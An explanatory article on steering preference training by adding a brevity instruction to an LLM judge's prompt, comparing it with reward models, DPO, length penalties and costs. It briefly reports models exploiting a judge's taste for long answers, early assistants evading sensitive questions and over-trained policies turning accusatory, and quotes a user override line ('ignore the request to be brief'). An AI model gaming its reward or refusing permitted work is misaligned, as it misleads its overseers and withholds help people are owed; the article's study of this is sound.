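# Writing a preference into an LLM judge's prompt instead of training a new reward model

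## What does it mean to put a preference in a judge's prompt?

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that people prefer. This stage requires judgements about which answers are better. Developers can collect comparisons and train a second model to imitate them, or they can write the preference into the prompt of a language model that judges the answers.

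Suppose a developer's chat model is helpful but long-winded, and the developer wants shorter answers that are still helpful. With a prompted judge, the developer adds a sentence to the judge's prompt, such as "where both answers are equally helpful, prefer the shorter one". How much other work that sentence replaces depends on where the judge is used in the training process.

The model under training is called the policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a generative model that takes a prompt x and returns an answer y. The policy gives every possible answer a probability, π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Making the policy terser means changing its weights so that short answers become more likely and long ones less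 likely. Words in a judge's prompt can change those weights only after they have been turned into numbers that a training algorithm can use.

### Human labels and a reward model

In the oldest of the three common pipelines, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A preference label records that choice and consists of the prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the other answer y⁻. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives one reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Its running example comes from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred the longer answer.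 The label doesn't record whether the reason was the accuracy, the caveat, the length or something else, so developers need many labels before a pattern emerges.

A reward model turns those choices into a score for any answer. Developers often build it from a pretrained language model by removing the final layer, which outputs tokens, and attaching one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the labels. It sets the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training the reward model means minimising this loss, averaged over all the labels:

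−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the preferred answer scores two points above the other, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a two-point gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

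The developer then trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers. If the score were the whole objective, the policy could drift towards strange text that an imperfect reward model happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation, which is training that keeps raising the score after real quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

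To get shorter answers from this pipeline, the developer rewrites the raters' guidelines, has people relabel the pairs of answers, trains a new reward model on those labels, and trains the policy against it. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies relabelling and training the new reward model as the expensive steps.

A reward model trained on old labels can keep rewarding behaviour that its developers no longer want. Early assistants from the AI company Anthropic often dodged sensitive questions, because the company had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless of two answers and an evasive answer is harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) changed the guidelines for the people who tested the models, telling them to favour an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasion.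 But their human-feedback reward model was trained on labels collected before this change, and they thought it probably still rewarded evasiveness.

### AI labels and a reward model

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or score answers. Its labels and scores are called AI feedback, and the part of its prompt that specifies which answers to favour is called the preference instruction. The simplest way to use a judge is to replace the human raters with it and keep all the later steps the same.

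*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) labels preferences using a prompt that opens with a description of the task. In its detailed version, this preamble resembles the guidelines that human raters get. Worked examples may follow, then the text, the two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than a written verdict. They normalise these probabilities to get a soft label, say 0.6 to 0.4. Because judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt, the researchers repeat the query with the two answers swapped and average the results.

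Soft labels require only a small change to the reward model's loss. If p is the judge's probability that answer 1 is better, and d is the score of answer 1 minus the score of answer 2, the loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). When p = 1, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss. Policy training then proceeds as it did with human labels.

To make the long-winded chat model briefer, the developer edits the preference instruction, runs the judge over the stored pairs again, trains a new reward model on the resulting labels and retrains the policy. No person has to compare answers. However, the instruction directly affects only the labelling. The reward model's input is a prompt and an answer, so it learns the preference for brevity only to the extent that the labels reflect it.

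### Direct judging

The developer can also drop the reward model and use the judge's verdicts as the training signal. Lee and colleagues ask the judge to rate a single answer from 1 to 10, take the probability P(i) it assigns to each rating i, and compute the weighted sum Σ i·P(i). If the judge splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, for example, the score is 7.5. They then rescale the score to the range from −1 to 1 and use it in place of r(x, y) in the objective above.

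Guo and colleagues work with comparisons. At each training step they draw a prompt, sample two answers from the policy as it currently is, ask the judge which is better, and update the policy at once. One of the update rules they use is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

This loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but it replaces the reward model's score with a constant β times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting model. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one.

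Recent models are still trained this way. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research experiments, and in one baseline the same model also scores the plans. The grading prompt is open-ended and calls for reasoning and a detailed report before the score.

Direct judging uses no stored labels or reward model, so a developer who wants shorter answers only has to edit the preference instruction and retrain the policy.

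| When the preference changes | Human labels and a reward model | AI labels and a reward model | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer rewrites | Guidelines for raters | The judge's prompt | The judge's prompt |
| New set of labels before training | Yes, from people | Yes, from the judge | No; the judge gives verdicts during training |
| New reward model | Yes | Yes | No |
| New training run for the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

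Guo and colleagues write that changing the judge's prompt gives flexibility without "any extra computation (such as retraining the RM [reward model])". This is true of the reward model, but the policy, the chat model being trained, still needs a new training run. When they compared a judge that favoured helpful answers with judges that favoured "helpful and short" and "helpful and very short" ones, they trained a separate policy for each prompt. They estimate that a visible change in a model's behaviour took about 2,000 training steps, or some 256,000 samples. A new sentence in the judge's prompt is therefore easy to write, but it doesn't affect the chat model until a training run of roughly that kind has finished.

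### Where the idea came from

The idea of steering a reward with written instructions is older than LLM judges. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) divided the learning between a reward model, which learns what to achieve, and a policy, which learns how to achieve it. They suggested conditioning the reward function on written instructions, so that people could specify many different goals for an agent in the same environment. They credited the idea to *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), which trained an instruction-conditional reward model alongside a policy on tasks such as arranging coloured blocks. That reward model had to learn what the instructions meant from expert examples of completed ones, whereas an LLM judge has already learned to read instructions in general during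 its earlier training.

Constitutional AI used written principles to train a chat assistant. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and drew one at random for each pair of answers; one of them begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" A language model answered in multiple-choice form, and its normalised probabilities became the labels. The team mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They report that the rest of the pipeline was exactly the same as with human labels. This implies that the reward model (they call it a preference model) scored conversations without any principle in its input and learned something like a blend of the 16.

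One stated aim of "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" was to make revision faster by removing the need for new human labels whenever the objective changed. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or padded their answers with stock reassurance. The team reworded some principles to steer the judge away from over-reactive and accusatory answers. Behaviour seemed to improve, though they report this as an impression and give no measurement. When a reward model sits between the judge and the policy, a rewording like this can affect the policy only through new labels and a new reward model.

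In later work, the scoring model still receives the instruction when it scores an answer. In direct judging, the prompted judge scores the policy's answers during training. SALMON, a system that Guo and colleagues cite, uses a trained reward model that takes the principles as part of its input.

### Instructing the judge and instructing the finished model

The developer in the example could more simply write "be brief" in the finished chat model's prompt and train nothing. That instruction has to be there each time someone uses the model, and the developer can change it in a minute. The sentence in the judge's prompt, even if it is worded almost identically, instead affects which answers training makes more probable. Its effect stays in the policy's weights after the judge is no longer used, and the policy's own prompt never has to include it. If the shorter answers turn out to be too short,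 deleting the sentence from the judge's prompt won't change the model already trained.

The same instruction can go to both the judge and the policy. In the 2018 work on goal specifications, the policies were language-conditional, so they received the instruction that determined the reward. In the example of shorter answers, only the judge gets the instruction, and the policy has to become brief on prompts that do not mention length.

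Leike and colleagues saw a security advantage in giving instructions to the reward function. They described such instructions as "a separate privileged channel", easier to protect and harder to spoof than anything in the agent's observations. Putting a preference in a judge's prompt keeps part of this advantage. A user who types "ignore the request to be brief" can work against an instruction in the chat model's prompt, but can't reach a judge that ran during training. The policy's answers do reach that judge, though, in the same prompt as the preference instruction, so the channel is less separate than the one Leike and colleagues had in mind.

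## How does asking a judge for shorter answers change the trained model?

A brevity instruction changes the trained model by changing which answer in a pair the judge prefers. Guo and colleagues tested this with online AI feedback, their version of direct judging. "Online" means the judge compares answers the policy has just written. In the offline version, the policy learns from pairs that another model usually wrote before training began, so it gets no feedback on its own answers.

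### One training step

At each step, the policy writes two answers, the judge compares them in both orders, and the DPO loss updates the policy. Sampling needs some randomness so that the two answers differ and the judge has something to compare. Guo and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.9. If the judge's log-probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token are a and b, the softmax function turns them into a preference for the first answer of e^a / (e^a + e^b), which depends only on the difference a − b. The answer with the higher preference, averaged over the two orders, becomes y⁺ and the other becomes y⁻.

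The DPO loss is easier to follow with a shorthand. Let

m = log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]

so that the loss is −log σ(βm). The quantity m measures how far training has already moved the policy towards y⁺ and away from y⁻, compared with the starting model. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.1. Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's weights gives

−β σ(−βm) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

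Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. The factor β σ(−βm) scales the update. It is 0.05 when m is zero and shrinks as m grows, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly has less influence.

The policy's weights also affect the loss indirectly, because they determine which two answers the judge compares. Guo and colleagues ignore this effect by treating the answers and the label as fixed data, so they send no gradient back through the sampling or the judging. The training algorithm therefore needs only two token probabilities from the judge and no access to its weights, and any model that provides those probabilities can be the judge.

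Lee and colleagues tested an alternative in which the judge rates one answer at a time and the rescaled rating is the reward. They update the policy with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning rule that raises an answer's probability if its reward is higher than a baseline. The baseline here is a second model's prediction of the reward. If it is 0.4, a short answer with a reward of 0.6 becomes more likely and a long one with a reward of 0.3 becomes less likely. A brevity instruction would need different wording here, because "prefer the shorter one" assumes the judge sees two answers. A judge that sees a single answer of 110 tokens has to decide whether that is long for the question.

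### One pair worked by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the policy writes two answers. The long one, at 110 tokens, gives the steps, explains why cold water works and warns against bleach. The short one gives only the steps, in 45 tokens. The table shows the judge's log-probabilities for "1" and "2" under two preference instructions, and the preference for the long answer calculated from them.

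| Preference instruction | Long answer shown first | Short answer shown first | Average preference for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more helpful answer | "1" −0.30, "2" −1.50: 0.77 for the long answer | "1" −1.10, "2" −0.50: 0.65 for the long answer | 0.71 |
| Same, but prefer the shorter answer when quality is similar | "1" −1.30, "2" −0.40: 0.29 for the long answer | "1" −0.35, "2" −1.40: 0.26 for the long answer | 0.27 |

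Under the first instruction, the long answer becomes y⁺. At the start of training the policy and the starting model are the same, so m is zero, the loss is 0.69, and the update pushes the long answer's probability up and the short one's down with a strength of 0.05. The second instruction adds one sentence, which for this pair makes the short answer y⁺. The loss and the strength stay the same, but the update now pushes the short answer's probability up and the long one's down.

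The brevity sentence can flip the label only because the two answers were close. Suppose the short answer had left out a necessary step, and the judge's score for the long one fell only from 0.95 to 0.80 under the second instruction. The label would stay the same. Because the loss uses only the order of the two answers, the instruction affects the policy only through the labels it flips.

Later in training, the policy may have moved so far towards the short answer that m is 5. The loss for the same pair is then 0.47 and the strength of the push is 0.038. By then, though, the policy will rarely write either of these texts again. The update also affects answers to other questions because all answers share the same weights. Making this short answer more likely makes the policy a little more likely to leave out the background and the warning elsewhere. Guo and colleagues use batches of 128 over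 several thousand steps, so these small pushes can add up.

In online training, the pairs also change as the policy's answers get shorter. The judge might compare answers of 60 and 35 tokens instead of 110 and 45. The instruction names no target length, so it keeps shortening answers as long as the judge rates the shorter of two answers about as good. The effect weakens when further cuts start to remove content that the judge rewards.

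### Position bias and the cost of swapping

In the example, the judge has a slight bias towards the answer shown first, so the long answer gets 0.77 in one order and 0.65 in the other. Averaging over both orders matters most when the two answers score closely, because a small bias could then decide the label. However, averaging doubles the number of calls to the judge.

Newer judges may have less need for averaging over both answer orders. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When shown two identical answers, none of them favoured a position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, this test is easy because the judges could declare a tie, which is the obvious verdict on identical answers. A judge in online AI feedback has to divide its preference between "1" and "2", often for two different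 answers of nearly equal quality. One remedy that Soumik compared keeps a verdict only if it stays the same when the answers are swapped, and otherwise records a tie. A tie gives no label for DPO training, so a developer using that rule would have to discard the pair, whereas averaging nearly always yields a label.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages whose developers rank answers with fewer judge calls. They sample 16 answers to each prompt and place them in a ring, and the judge compares each answer only with its neighbours. This takes 16 calls, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. Each answer appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a constant advantage for the first position helps all 16 equally and doesn't affect the ranking. An individual verdict can still be wrong because of position, since no pair appears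 in both orders.

### The length experiment

Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small version of a Google language model, as the policy and the large version, PaLM 2-L, as the judge. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset of conversations between people and an assistant. The judge for their reference policy assessed only helpfulness. They then trained two more policies, changing only the wording of the judge's prompt.

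The "helpful and short" and "helpful and very short" prompts differ in more than how strongly they ask for brevity. The first adds one sentence that makes brevity a tie-break. When two answers are of similar quality, "the shorter one should always be preferred". The second makes brevity part of the goal throughout. The judge has to find the answer that is "more helpful and shorter", consider whether it helps "in the shortest way", and finally pick the most helpful, honest and shortest one. "Shorter" also replaces "honest" in the opening sentence, although honesty still appears further down.

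| Judge's prompt | Role of brevity | Average length of the policy's answers | Human quality score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Mentioned only as sometimes helpful in practical matters | About 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | Tie-break | About 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | Part of the goal | About 40 tokens | 3.26 |

Asking the judge for shorter answers made the trained model's answers much shorter, and the stronger wording shortened them more. Quality also fell compared with training on the helpfulness prompt. Before preference training, the model scored 3.19 on a five-point scale. The helpfulness prompt raised that by 0.89 points, the tie-break prompt by 0.53, and the "very short" prompt by 0.07. Guo and colleagues write that all three policies outperform the starting model. Their averages support this, but they give no margin of error, and 0.07 is so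 small that it's safer to call the "very short" policy and the starting model equal.

The 0.36 drop in the quality score is surprising, because a tie-break that only separated equally good answers should have left the score about the same. The judge may have applied the instruction too broadly and preferred short answers that were slightly worse. Or "similar" may cover small differences in quality, and small losses across thousands of pairs may add up to a visibly worse policy. The evaluation could also explain the drop.

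### What the quality scores measured

Guo and colleagues evaluated the policy trained to be "helpful and very short" for helpfulness. Human raters scored general quality, while another Google model, Gemini Pro, compared the answers using the helpfulness prompt without the brevity wording and found the shorter ones much less helpful. But the developer had asked for brevity at the expense of some helpfulness. An answer that leaves out the bleach warning is less helpful but shorter, as requested, and a helpfulness score reflects only the lost helpfulness. Part of the fall from 4.08 to 3.26 is therefore the requested result.

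Another part may come from the raters' own preference for long answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people and language models often have this preference, and they corrected for it in a different task, summarising Reddit posts. They sorted the summaries from each training method into six groups by length and compared quality within each group. They report no such comparison for the brevity policies, though it would have been useful. If the "very short" policy's 40-token answers were better than the 40-token answers that the starting model happens to write, then training had taught the policy to write better short answers, and the near-equal averages would not show that improvement.

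The experiment also has no rival that was trying to be brief. The graphs include a policy trained with a reward model on human labels and another with a reward model on AI labels, but only for reference, and nobody had selected those labels for shortness. So the experiment shows that a sentence in the judge's prompt can steer length. It can't show whether the sentence steers as well as new labels would, because no reward model was trained for brevity. (The comparisons of general quality in the same paper, and of judges of different sizes, bear on what a prompted judge can replace.)

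An even simpler alternative is to have a computer count tokens. Because length is so easy to measure, it is a convenient test of whether the instruction worked, but it is also the preference for which a judge is least necessary. Guo and colleagues call length a "simple test-bed" and expect prompting a judge to work for qualities such as impartiality too.

The developer could also put the tie-break in code and leave the judge's prompt alone. For example, the code could label the shorter answer y⁺ whenever the judge's average preference is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worked example, the helpfulness judge gave the long answer 0.71, so this rule would keep the label, but limits of 0.25 and 0.75 would flip it. With this approach, the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be for the tie-break to apply, whereas with the sentence in the prompt, the judge decides this anew for each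 pair.

Asking a finished chat model for short answers does not fully replace training it to give them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models often used more words than needed even when their instructions explicitly asked for concise answers.

### Length bias

The reference policy's answers were 120 tokens long partly because of the judge. Guo and colleagues found that online AI feedback tends to make answers significantly longer when the judge isn't asked to favor short ones, so an instruction to favor them has to counteract that effect.

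Length bias is the tendency of a judge or rater to favour longer answers whatever their quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it on pairs for which the right choice is known, as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. For example, a judge that is right 85% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second has a length bias of 25 percentage points. An unbiased judge may still make many mistakes, but it makes them equally often in both groups.

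The bias toward longer answers starts with human preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, and a reward model trained on such labels learns to treat length as a sign of quality. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement a chat model gets from ordinary training on human preferences. Prompted judges also have this bias, sometimes more strongly than people do. For spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) puts the preference for longer answers at 17.3% among LLM judges and 12.9% among human judges.

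Current judges differ in how much they favour longer answers. Soumik had 50 answers expanded to about 2.8 times their length without adding anything of value, so an unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. OpenAI's GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers at −0.12. Over 50 pairs, Claude's score means only six more verdicts for the short answers than for the long ones, which is weak evidence of a preference for brevity. Llama's surplus of 22 verdicts for the long answers is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper prominently claims that all five judges prefer conciseness, but its own scores contradict this. The scores are more reliable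 than the claim because they match the detailed description of the method.

Reward models also differ in how they treat length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lengthened correct answers and found that an older reward model favoured the wordier versions, while several newer ones penalised them. It also found that attempts to remove length bias can go so far that a reward model prefers a concise wrong answer to a correct one.

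These differences make the effect of a brevity sentence hard to predict from its wording. With a judge like Llama 3.3-70B, the sentence has to overcome a strong bias towards long answers. Telling such a judge to prefer the shorter answer only in a tie may be too weak, because it will seldom rate a long answer and a short one as equal. Such a bias may be one reason why "helpful and short" shortened the answers of Guo and colleagues' policy by only about 30 tokens. With a judge that already favours short answers, the same sentence could shorten them too much. A developer can check this before training by running the judge, with and without the sentence, on some pairs in which one answer is padded.

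Longer answers are sometimes better, which complicates any attempt to remove the bias toward them. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete, longer version in 88% to 100% of cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length more than doubled the models' failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

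### Length penalties in code

If only length matters, code can compute the entire reward. *Controlled Diversity* (2025) builds the reward from the squared difference between an answer's length and a target length, and notes that this makes a reward model unnecessary. But developers usually want answers that are both good and short, so they have to combine the length term with a quality score, and the obvious way to combine them works badly.

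The obvious way to get shorter answers is to subtract a length penalty from the quality score. The policy then trains on R − λℓ, where R is the quality score, ℓ is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. To use invented numbers again, suppose λ is 0.002, a good answer scores 0.9 and takes 400 tokens, and a nearly empty one scores 0.2 and takes 10. The good answer ends up with 0.10 and the nearly empty one with 0.18, so the policy can easily raise its reward by writing almost nothing. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried several values of λ, and each time training quickly shortened the answers and damaged the quality score.

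Where answers are right or wrong, developers can close this loophole by applying the penalty only to right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for one widely used version. A wrong answer gets zero, and a right one gets

1 − α · σ((ℓ − mean)/std)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the right answers to the same prompt. With α at 0.6, a right answer of average length earns 0.70 and one that is two standard deviations longer earns 0.47. As long as α is below 1, even a very long right answer beats a wrong one. But this needs a way of telling right from wrong, and most chat answers are neither.

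Li and colleagues therefore divide by a length term instead of subtracting one. Their reward is R / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄), where ℓ̄ is the average length of all the answers sampled for that prompt. With their α of 0.33, the good answer from the example keeps 0.55 and the empty one 0.20, so a bad answer gains little by being short. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, against a trained reward model. Without length control, its answers on a chat benchmark grew from an average of 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With length control, they averaged 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score was slightly higher, at 92.8 compared with 90.6.

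Multiplying still causes a problem when the quality scores are close together, as a judge's often are. Methods of this kind sample a group of answers and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If four answers have quality scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, the average is 0.73, so training should make the third answer slightly more likely. If the first answer then gets a bonus of 0.08 for being the shortest, its score rises to 0.78 and the average rises to 0.75. The third answer is now below average, so training makes it less likely even though its score hasn't changed. The first answer is reinforced most, despite having the lowest quality score.

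Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often such reversals happen. Li and colleagues' formula reversed 11.5% of the updates when applied to scores from an LLM judge, compared with 5.1% for scores from a trained reward model. Weng, Bi and colleagues' own method uses quality alone to identify the above-average answers, then adds a limited bonus only to the shorter answers in that group. The bonus is larger when the answers in the group are closer in quality, so it works much like the tie-break in Guo and colleagues' prompt, except that code does the arithmetic.

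With an LLM judge supplying the quality scores, this method cut the average output of a small Qwen model by 29%, from 4,248 to 3,016 tokens, while its average benchmark score barely changed, from 24.50 to 24.48. The policy trained by Guo and colleagues lost 0.36 points, from 4.08 to 3.72, for a 25% cut. The two results are not directly comparable. Weng and colleagues count the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and reasoning may contain more that can be cut without lowering quality. They also measure quality with automatic benchmarks, two of which use GPT-4.1 as the judge, whereas Guo and colleagues' scores come from people.

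Controlling length in code doesn't always work this well. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that when new preference pairs were collected in rounds, DPO with a length penalty reduced the average length only from 1,709 to 1,613. The paper describes such methods as often unstable.

### What has changed since 2024

Training with an LLM judge still makes answers longer when nothing else limits their length. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, using a judge's verdict as the main reward and a coded term to keep answers near the length of a reference text. Without the coded term, one model's answers grew from 98 to 130 tokens and its score rose from 44 to 54, while another's answers grew from 97 to 149 tokens and its score rose from 49 to 67. The paper interprets this as the models exploiting the judge's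 preference for longer answers. Some of the extra words may have been useful steps, though, and the judge's scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

The bigger change is that many models now write a long reasoning trace before the answer, and the judge often sees only the answer. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training in which output length grew rapidly, mostly in the reasoning, while the judge compared only the final answers. Rewording the judge's prompt could not have fixed this, because the judge never saw the reasoning. Nvidia added a bonus, computed in code, for answers that were short relative to others for the same prompt, and a further bonus for those that were also high quality. It reports 30% less verbosity with no loss of accuracy.

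The developers of the Indian-language model also hid the reasoning from their judge, and had to try three coded designs to control its length. Rewarding the shortest trace eliminated the reasoning. Penalizing traces both shorter and longer than a target length cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, by more than 25 points. The developers settled on penalizing only excessive length, which gives the policy no target length.

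Some researchers do show the judge the reasoning and write the preference for brevity into its prompt. *ConciseRL* (Dumitru, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 mini to rate the conciseness of a reasoning trace from 1 to 10. The judge is instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct. Code checks the final answer against the known solution, and a wrong answer gets no reward. The argument for using a judge is that two traces of equal length can differ in how repetitive they are, which a token count can't detect.

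ConciseRL compares the judge with a coded penalty (the one with α above), which Guo and colleagues' experiment did not do. Over five benchmarks, a small model trained with the judge averaged 49.3% accuracy with traces 34% as long as the originals. With the coded penalty tuned to give about the same length, accuracy averaged only 43.5%. A milder penalty matched the judge's 49.3%, but with traces 44% as long as the originals. These averages favour the judge, but its lead at the matched length comes from two sets of mathematics problems. On the other three benchmarks, the coded penalty was more accurate, with somewhat longer traces.

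These problems have known solutions, so code can check correctness while the judge scores style. Code can't check chat answers in the same way, so a judge asked for shorter ones has to weigh brevity against helpfulness itself, as PaLM 2-L did. Weng and colleagues had most of what a fair test would need, namely open-ended prompts, an LLM judge and a good coded bonus, but they did not include a run in which the judge's prompt asked for shorter answers.

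## What does a prompted judge save, and what does it cost, compared with a reward model?

Writing a preference into a judge's prompt costs almost nothing and saves the developer the large expense of building a reward model. But the developer pays for every comparison the judge makes, while a reward model is cheap to run. If both judge equally well, the choice depends mostly on how often the preference changes and how many answers need a score.

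The table sets out what each pipeline requires after a change of preference. The prices are 2023 estimates by Lee and colleagues.

| After a change of preference | Human labels and a reward model | AI labels and a reward model | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | Tens of thousands to over a million, from people | A similar number, from the judge | None in advance; the judge compares some 256,000 pairs during training |
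| Models to retrain | Reward model and policy | Reward model and policy | Policy |
| Price of one comparison | $0.67, paid once per label | $0.06, paid once per label | $0.06, paid for every pair in every run |
| Delay | Labelling by people, then two training runs | Labelling by the judge, then two training runs | One training run |
| Who can inspect the criterion | Anyone can read the raters' guidelines, but the reward model may have learned something else | Anyone with the prompt can read it, but the reward model may have learned something else | Anyone with the prompt can read the wording that the judge applies |

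### The price of labels

The number of labels varies widely between projects. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports 33,207 preference annotations for InstructGPT and 1,418,091 for LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model.

Lee and colleagues compared the cost of a human label and an AI label for choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The post and summaries average 304 words in total, and Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, so a human label would cost about $0.67. For the AI label, they used GPT-4's list price at the time, $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. The judge reads 830 tokens and writes a 61-token rationale, then repeats this with the order of the summaries swapped. The total is $0.057, which they round to $0.06.

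At those rates, LLaMA-2-Chat's labels would have cost about $950,000 with human raters and $81,000 with GPT-4. These are rough estimates because conversations are often longer than Reddit summaries. Lee and colleagues also leave out the cost of training raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge.

Human labels also take time, and one round is rarely enough. A reward model learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Developers usually respond by collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers. Sun and colleagues note that Anthropic updated an early reward model every week for this reason, and that Meta collected preferences for LLaMA-2-Chat weekly over five rounds.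 A developer who relies on human labels therefore keeps paying for them even when the preference stays the same.

### What one training run costs with a judge

Guo and colleagues needed 2,000 steps to get a visible change. Those steps involve 256,000 pairs, or 512,000 calls if the judge processes each pair in both orders. At 830 tokens per call, the judge processes about 425 million tokens.

The total depends on the price per token and on how much the judge writes before it decides. The table below compares GPT-4's 2023 price with a lower price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. The lower price is a round figure for illustration, and a developer can replace it with any model's current list price.

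| What the judge writes per call | GPT-4's 2023 price | $1 and $5 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token, "1" or "2" | $12,800 | $430 |
| A rationale of 61 tokens | $14,600 | $580 |
| Reasoning of 1,000 tokens | $43,500 | $3,000 |

The first row is closest to Guo and colleagues' setup, because their judge wrote no rationale. The last row is more relevant to current judges, many of which reason at length. At the lower price, the reasoning accounts for six-sevenths of the cost.

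People could label the same 256,000 pairs for about $171,000, but the delays would be a bigger problem than the money. The policy writes new answers at every step, so training would have to stop 2,000 times, each time waiting for raters to compare 128 pairs. Guo and colleagues consider this kind of human feedback prohibitively expensive. A judge makes feedback on the policy's current answers affordable, which is a separate benefit from being able to edit the preference.

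Longer runs cost proportionally more. The graphs for the brevity policies extend to 6,000 steps, which would triple every figure in the table.

### When a reward model is cheaper

A judge is almost always cheaper than human labels. But using it to score answers directly during training takes more of its time than using it to label data for a reward model. A judge could label all 92,000 comparisons in Lee and colleagues' summarisation dataset for about $5,300 at the 2023 price, and the resulting reward model could then score every answer the policy writes. With direct judging in batches of 128, the judge passes 92,000 comparisons after about 720 steps and has made 2.8 times as many by step 2,000.

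The gap widens when the developer trains several policies on the same preference. Five runs of 2,000 steps would need 1.28 million direct comparisons, whereas the reward model would need only its original 92,000, as long as it stayed accurate. If the developer changes the preference before each run, the reward model needs new labels every time and loses most of this advantage. Direct judging still uses more judge calls in that case, but it avoids five rounds of labelling and reward-model training.

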